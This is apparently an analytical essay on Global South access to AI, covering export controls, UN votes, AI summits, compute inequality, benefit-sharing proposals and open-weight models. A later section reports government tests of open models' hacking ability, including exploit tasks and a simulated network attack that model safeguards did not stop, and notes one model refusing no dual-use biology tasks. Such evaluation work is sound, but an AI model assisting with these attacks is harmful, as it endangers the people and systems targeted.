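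Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists ten African and twelve Asian founders, as well as Brazil. Seven more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). Brazil and Indonesia joined China's organisation four months before the United States put them on its list of five. The American rule cites diversion, and there is no public evidence that their membership influenced the decision.

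The benefits to members are less clear. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years. Shared among some 130 countries, that is about eight places a year each. They would help a ministry train its staff but would not give it any computing power. China gets more: a headquarters in Shanghai, potential customers for its chips and models, and support at the UN.

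China also restricts exports itself. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public and access through websites and apps. A foreign hospital could therefore keep using a Chinese model over the internet, but a company would apparently need Beijing's permission to install a restricted one in the hospital's own data centre. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse, much as American officials say of their own controls.

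China has published a "Xiong'an Vision" that calls for open-source cooperation and equitable access to frontier AI for developing nations, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). But China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004 and has kept India out of it. This record suggests that China objects to controls mainly when others apply them to China.

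BRICS, the grouping that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, takes a milder position. In a statement on AI agreed in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and for rules that meet "the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South". The members could hardly have agreed on anything stronger, since the United Arab Emirates, which joined in 2024, had settled the outline of its big American chip deal only two months before.

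Ahmad (2026), in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, an essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, compares American AI to the civilian nuclear technology that President Eisenhower offered to share with other countries in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He writes that the nuclear knowledge "was leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction", and that Pakistan felt this through decades of American sanctions. He argues that a Pakistani university or a Nigerian finance company that builds its work on an American model likewise depends on permission that somebody else can cancel. The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 supports his argument.

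But Pakistan's history also gives suppliers a strong reason to attach conditions to dangerous exports. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran its uranium enrichment programme, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### India on both sides

India was the only BRICS member that did not vote for the peaceful-uses resolution in 2024. It abstained on the whole text and, like the United States, voted against the paragraph on export restrictions. India coined the phrase "nuclear apartheid", but its position had changed by the time of the vote. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined three of the four main export-control groups, which are the kind of group the resolution criticises. Those three cover missiles, conventional arms and dual-use goods, and chemical and biological materials. India was probably also reluctant to endorse a Chinese text on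 fair access while China was blocking its entry to the fourth group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

India still presents itself as a voice for countries that lack AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "governance is also about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". A year later he hosted the next summit in New Delhi, the first in the series to be held in a developing country. That same week, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to chips. Its members are countries that the US government trusts, and most of the Global South is outside it.

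*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls India, Singapore and South Korea "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technical capacity and diplomatic freedom to deal with both the United States and China. Such states delay commitments, align with one side only on some issues, and carry ideas about rules between the two camps. Tran argues that staying out of both camps is harder than it was in the Cold War, because trade and technology tie every country to both powers. The swing-state description fits India's conduct fairly well, but few other developing countries could copy India, because the strategy requires a market or an industry that both sides want.

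### What African governments ask for

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, calls for an "Africa-centric" and development-oriented approach. It discusses electricity, data, skills and African languages much more than foreign export controls. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments added plans for an Africa AI Council and a $60 billion fund. They also want control over African data, which foreign companies have often collected with little benefit to Africa.

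These priorities make sense because current American rules place few restrictions on most of the continent. Kenya's location doesn't trigger a US licence requirement for chips, but few Kenyan institutions can afford a large cluster or find reliable power for one. If Washington abolished every chip control, most African countries would gain little at first. A sudden loss of access to American models, like the one in June, would hurt them much sooner.

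### Rules written by others

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI quantified the second complaint in its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the declaration from the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Seven countries had taken part in all seven initiatives, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none.

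The first of these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven members could have joined them all. The 118 figure is better evidence, because the list also included declarations that any government could have signed if the hosts had invited it to. The report also found that no developing country hosted any of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large models, which must mean it did not count China as a developing country.

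Mills lists the advisory body's seven main recommendations, and the UN has acted at least partly on most of them. The General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel presented a preliminary report there, and Secretary-General António Guterres announced a fund and a network for training and expertise (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The UN also turned its technology envoy's staff into a permanent office for digital technology, which is close to the AI office the advisory body wanted. The two remaining proposals, an exchange on technical standards and a global framework for data, have moved more slowly.

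None of these bodies can order a state to sell chips or a company to open a model. Even so, agreement on them has weakened since 2024.

| Date | General Assembly text | Result | How the blocs divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | No vote | Consensus |
| July 2024 | China-led resolution on building AI capacity | No vote | Consensus |
| August 2025 | Creation of the scientific panel and Dialogue | No vote | Consensus |
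| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117–2–2 | United States and Paraguay against; Europe, China, Russia and many developing countries in favour |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance (committee vote) | 79–57–47 | Western states and Japan against; developing countries divided |

The two resolutions of 2024 differed mainly in emphasis. The American one called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The Chinese one called for help for developing countries and for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which reads as a criticism of export controls. Each power co-sponsored the other's resolution, which was easy because neither was binding.

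By February 2026 the United States had turned against the process. It demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and asked for "the fair inclusion of developing countries". America's allies in Europe and Asia sided with the developing countries this time, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The split was plainly not between North and South, though about seventy of the UN's 193 members cast no vote, so the tally overstates how many governments actively supported the panel.

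Russia's draft divided developing countries. It received 79 votes in favour, with 42 abstentions according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant and 47 according to other reports. Even if all 79 votes came from the Group of 77, more than fifty of the group's 134 members did not vote for it. Kommersant lists the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making the rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the second Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

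Russia's commitment to UN rules has limits. Its draft left out military AI, and in 2025 it had joined the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a resolution to hold UN talks on that subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China has been selective too. Neither China nor the United States signed a 22-country declaration, led by Finland and Norway in September 2026, that called for compulsory testing of frontier systems before release, Mills reports.

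### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summits were small. Britain chose which governments to invite to Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration. The signatories included China, India and Brazil, but only three African states: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and only Singapore among them belonged to the Group of 77. Ministers from more countries signed a second statement, but China did not.

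France then made India co-chair of the Paris summit in February 2025. About sixty countries and organisations signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, including China and the African Union Commission, but the United States and Britain refused. Nearly ninety signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, including both the United States and China. That declaration took note of a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, whereas the American diffusion rule of the year before was meant to restrict exports of advanced AI chips.

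Attendance thus widened quickly, but the subject also changed, from catastrophic risks from frontier models at Bletchley to mostly the use of AI for development at New Delhi. The new hosts and many developing countries wanted this change, but it did not alter who makes the decisions that most affect developing countries' access to AI. Ahmad recounts that at New Delhi the White House's technology chief, Michael Kratsios, rejected multilateral governance in favour of deals between Washington and individual countries.

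### Whose risks come first

The third complaint comes more from scholars than from governments. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, two of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, argued in *Decolonial AI* (2020) that the AI industry repeats colonial patterns. Companies hire poorly paid workers in developing countries to label data, and they test products where legal protection is weak. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before its methods caused a scandal in the United States and Britain. They want developers to learn from the communities their systems affect, and they want those communities to help decide what counts as harm.

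Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, extends the argument to economics in *The New Empire of AI* (2024). She argues that poorer countries supply minerals, data and cheap labour to an industry whose profits and decision-making stay elsewhere, so AI may widen global inequality even when it works as intended. Neither work is mainly about export controls, but both explain why people in Nairobi or Johannesburg might see a plan to protect "humanity" from rogue actors as one made by those who already own the technology.

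In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) connect this critique to compute, arguing that US policy judges a model's danger by the computing power behind it, although much smaller systems can already do serious harm. Ukraine's army runs small targeting models on devices about 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Companies also sell surveillance tools that need no frontier model to governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, whose police can use them against dissidents. Controls on the best chips don't prevent either use, and Gupta and Reddie write that for the Global South, this kind of security amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment" because it makes countries there rent AI from companies in rich countries.

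Their point about neglected harms is well supported. Their claim about underdevelopment is weaker, and they give no figures for what any developing country lost. They say compute thresholds keep local innovators out, but the threshold in the US diffusion rule was far above what any African or Latin American developer was using, and the rule never took full effect. Developing countries do depend on rented AI, but high costs and limited electricity would cause much of that dependence under any export rules. The argument applies better to the exemption of November 2026, because that exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones.

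Some researchers in the Global South also worry about catastrophic risk from AI. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that the most advanced systems threaten developing countries more than others. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group on AI safety. The paper describes how AI that matches human abilities could worsen vulnerabilities that many of these countries share. Companies in rich countries could automate the office work they now send abroad, and later the factory work, and poorer countries would lose the advantage of cheap labour. Armed groups could fight more destructively in regions that already have the most wars; Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Weak institutions would give citizens little protection against a ruler with automated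 surveillance, or against large-scale manipulation.

Abungu and colleagues also worry about cultural subordination, and about developers losing control of their systems, which they think could lead to human extinction. They want everyone who cares about the Global South's people to try to influence how companies build the most capable systems. They do not ask the Global South to accept chip controls in return for protection. The risks they describe make the complaint about exclusion more serious, because the countries with the most to lose have almost no say over what those companies do. These risks also give those countries their own reason to want some limits on dangerous AI, whoever proposes them.

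Many politicians in developing countries would put access to AI before regulation. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He argued that countries must first be able to take part in the AI economy. Myanmar's experience with the internet, which Abungu and colleagues describe, is a warning about putting access first. The share of its people using the internet rose from less than 1 per cent in 2011 to about 44 per cent by 2020. They gained information and new ways to earn a living, but others used online platforms to spread hate speech that made ethnic violence worse.

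## Could shared benefits or open models make restriction fair?

A country that wants to take part in the AI economy can pay to use others' models, build its own, or run open models. Each option depends on computing power, and two countries have most of it.

### Who has the compute

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent, according to 2025 data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cited in Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski report that an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the two countries' combined share at about 90 per cent and attributes all fifty of the top-ranked models to them. Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and the developing world outside China share the remaining tenth.

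In a 2024 study that Gomes cites, Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins counted the regions where public cloud companies operate and checked which graphics processing units (GPUs, the kind of chip most AI runs on) customers could rent in each. They called countries with GPUs suited to training models "Compute North", those with GPUs suited only to running finished models "Compute South", and those with no GPUs for rent the "Compute Desert". Only 39 countries had a cloud region and 30 had GPUs, which leaves about 160 in the Compute Desert. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and all other countries combined had 52.

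That near-even split makes the gap look smaller than it is, because each region counts once, whatever its size. A country also may not control the data centres it hosts. One in Johannesburg may belong to Microsoft, which has to obey American law.

Most of the gap comes from a lack of money and electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, and it needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Outside China, export controls account for much less of the gap. The United States aimed its 2022 controls at China, and the caps it later planned for most other countries never took effect.

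### The price of a national model

Most governments don't need a frontier model, though. In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) estimated what Brazil or Mexico would pay to train a useful model of its own. Their benchmark was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They compared two chips, Nvidia's H100 and the older A100, and two schedules, 90 and 150 days. They calculated the number of chips needed by dividing the total operations by what one chip could do within the schedule at 55 per cent of its top speed. They then added up the hardware and electricity costs.

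The H100 scenarios cost $8 million to $14 million, and the A100 scenarios cost $19 million to $32 million because a buyer needs many more of the slower chips. Electricity cost at most $400,000. A longer training run needs fewer chips, so Malagon and colleagues advise governments with little hardware to train over a longer period. They tested each scenario against a budget of $52 million, a power supply of 10 megawatts and the 50,000-chip cap in the AI Diffusion Framework. Every scenario stayed within all three limits, and they conclude that export controls are not the bottleneck.

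The study's cost estimates are probably too low. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the real model, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, while the study's formula gives about 750,000. At DeepSeek's reported usage, the H100 scenarios would cost about $31 million and $51 million, the second only just within the budget. Salaries, data and failed experiments would be extra. But the finding about export controls still holds, because a 90-day run would need only about 1,300 chips.

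It doesn't extend to the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a training programme in 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Clusters at that scale have 100,000 chips or more, so a cap of 50,000 would have been a major constraint.

Brazil's situation has also changed. A cap does not affect small buyers, but the licence requirement of November 2026 applies even to a single chip. Malagon and colleagues chose São Paulo and Querétaro, in central Mexico, as their sites. The same project would now need US permission in São Paulo but not in Querétaro.

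### Income, access, compute and skills

Benefit sharing means giving states that lack frontier AI access to it, a share of its income or some of the resources to build it. The best-known plan for sharing income is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In one sample schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, now about $120 billion, then 1 per cent of the next slice and much higher rates further up. Recipients would give up nothing but might not get much. A company with annual profits of $200 billion would owe $800 million, or about $6 million for each of 130 developing countries.

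*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests sharing access to models through a "Frontier AI Collaborative", and cites Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries, as one example of a similar body. The Collaborative would buy or commission models from frontier developers, price them so that poorer countries could afford them, and pay for training and infrastructure. Member states and development programmes would fund it. In return, recipients might have to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. Several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would be obvious suppliers, so aid budgets could become revenue for their employers. Vaccine makers also receive aid money through Gavi, and this is a reason to scrutinise the prices rather than reject the plan.

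Countries have mostly obtained compute and skills through deals with a single government or company, such as OpenAI for Countries, and they often have to give something in return. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as one condition of getting American chips.

Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would do much for development, because many countries also lack the schools, infrastructure and local businesses needed to use AI. A Collaborative that tried to supply all of these would be very expensive.

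Recipients also worry that the supplier may later withdraw access. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States let the whole world use GPS but kept the power to deny it in a crisis, and Russia, China and even Europe, an American ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. A ministry that builds its services on a foreign model takes the same risk with much less money to build a replacement, and the American order of June 2026 showed how quickly access can end.

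Ho and colleagues mention a nuclear precedent that offers a partial answer. The IAEA keeps a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. If a member loses its supply for political reasons, it can buy from the bank under conditions the agency's board set in advance, without giving up its right to make its own fuel. An AI version could reserve computing time for countries that lose their supplier.

But reactor fuel lasts for years after delivery, while a supplier can cut off access to a model on its own servers within a day. Handing over the weights would prevent that, but nobody could then stop the recipient, or a thief, from misusing them. Ho and colleagues recognise that a Collaborative could spread dangerous capabilities in this way. Suppliers want to be able to withdraw access so that they can stop a country from using the model, which is what recipients fear. A country could keep shared money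 without endangering anyone, but money wouldn't give it a say over the technology.

### Controls with room for ordinary buyers

Some researchers would reduce the harm to importing countries by controlling only the largest projects. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes giving governments the ability to halt very large training runs. It mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling, and clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, as a trigger for scrutiny. The Brazilian or Mexican model would fall well below both thresholds, but it would be illegal under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans runs above 10²⁴ operations.

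Whoever sets the number therefore decides whether a middle-income country may train a model at all. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the number regularly as training becomes more efficient. A country with no seat on the panel could find that a project it had already paid for was no longer allowed.

Governments could also exempt small purchases. The Framework's exemption of about 1,700 H100s a year would have covered the Brazilian project even at DeepSeek's rate. In this respect the Framework, which put Brazil in the middle tier, was more generous to a Brazilian university than the rule that replaced it. Smugglers could split their orders to qualify, but the identity checks and chip registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could reveal that fifty small buyers had the same owner.

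Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, suggests pairing restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud computing. The provider can see how much computing a customer uses and stop a suspicious job, which it can't do with chips it has sold. This would suit a university that needs a cluster for three months, but it is less attractive to a tax office, which would have to keep citizens' records on a foreign company's machines and could still lose access suddenly.

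Regulators could also judge buyers by their conduct instead of their country, much as Belfield's chip agreement would judge states by theirs. Ho and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and monitors whether countries follow them. It tells countries on its "grey list" what to fix and removes them once they have fixed it. Nigeria and South Africa were both on the list from February 2023 to October 2025. They knew what they had to do, while Thailand and Brazil have no such guidance under the American chip rule. But most countries on the grey list have been developing countries, partly because proving compliance takes inspectors, lawyers and good records. A similar system for chips would need to help poorer governments pay for these.

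### The case for open weights

Once a country has downloaded an open-weight model, the supplier can't revoke access to it. Gomes argues that most countries can't train an advanced model but can download and adapt one, and that smaller versions run on ordinary servers. He thinks restricting such models without offering an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers.

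Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists similar benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can keep their data at home and pay only for computing, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Secure infrastructure for government use would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

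Companies' views on open weights tend to match their business interests. In July 2026, Nvidia, which sells the chips that open-weight models run on, published a joint statement in favour of them with Microsoft, Meta and others. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic, which lose customers to free models, were arguing against Chinese open-weight models in Washington that same week. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open weights could be "a dystopian hellscape".

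Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had commercial reasons to release Kimi K3's weights. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model in July because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. But the weights came with a restrictive licence, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported, so they weren't free for every use.

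### How well open models can hack

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first had 41 tasks, each requiring a model to turn a known flaw in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

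The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

The results exaggerate the danger in some ways. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route in, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the versions customers can use is smaller than the gap in scores. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from the browser test alone, which leaves a wide margin of error.

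A score of 0 against 20 on the most serious attacks suggests that Tom Uren was premature in arguing, a month earlier, that open models made the debate over restricting Anthropic's best models pointless (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). Restriction still delays the spread of these abilities, and several sources estimate by how long. AISI compared the hacking skills of open models with those of earlier closed ones, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks both hacking and general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the leading open model's score on a general index and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it.

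| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

All four compare open models with closed ones that the public can use, and the leading companies may have better models in private.

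The July test of Kimi K3 is already out of date, because Moonshot released the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), and it removed hacking-related data from the training material. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that this reduced the share of real software flaws the model could exploit from 90.5 to 81 per cent on Moonshot's own test. The model is still good at hacking, though Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison.

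Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, another open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000, which ordinary criminals can afford, and their victims could be anywhere.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities for free. A bank in Lagos benefits directly only if it has that access; otherwise it faces the same attackers a few months later with no head start. Early access would therefore give defenders in developing countries a share of the safety that restriction is supposed to provide. Ho and colleagues make a similar proposal, to use the Collaborative's models to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Banks, hospitals and power companies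 could use the models through monitored servers without receiving the weights.

Biology is harder, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software fix. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hendrycks and colleagues want to ban releasing the weights of virologist-level models. This would be fairer than licensing by country, because the same rule would apply to developers in Beijing and California, and they could still release weaker models. But the US and Chinese governments would both have to trust the tests of whether a model has reached that level. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so China is unlikely to accept its results.

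### Running the models, and relying on Beijing

Running a model with free weights still requires expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 18 chips. These would cost about $600,000 at the price Malagon and colleagues assume, excluding servers and electricity. A ministry could afford that, but few schools or clinics could. A buyer in Brazil or Indonesia would also need an American licence for the chips.

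Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models from a year earlier or less. Such models could be good enough for many public services, but they would be a poor defence against an attacker using the current best model.

The best open models are also Chinese. Beijing's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think China might hold back future models, for example if somebody used one to attack Chinese interests. The leading American open model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier, so losing Chinese releases would set users back by about three months. That estimate depends heavily on Amazon, which had released Ergo's weights only two days earlier. Washington could also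 limit access to Chinese open models, as it was reportedly considering in July.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, and the machines to run them, so that they don't depend on a download site staying open. Neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off a stored copy, but it falls further behind the frontier over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and 93 days behind a month later.
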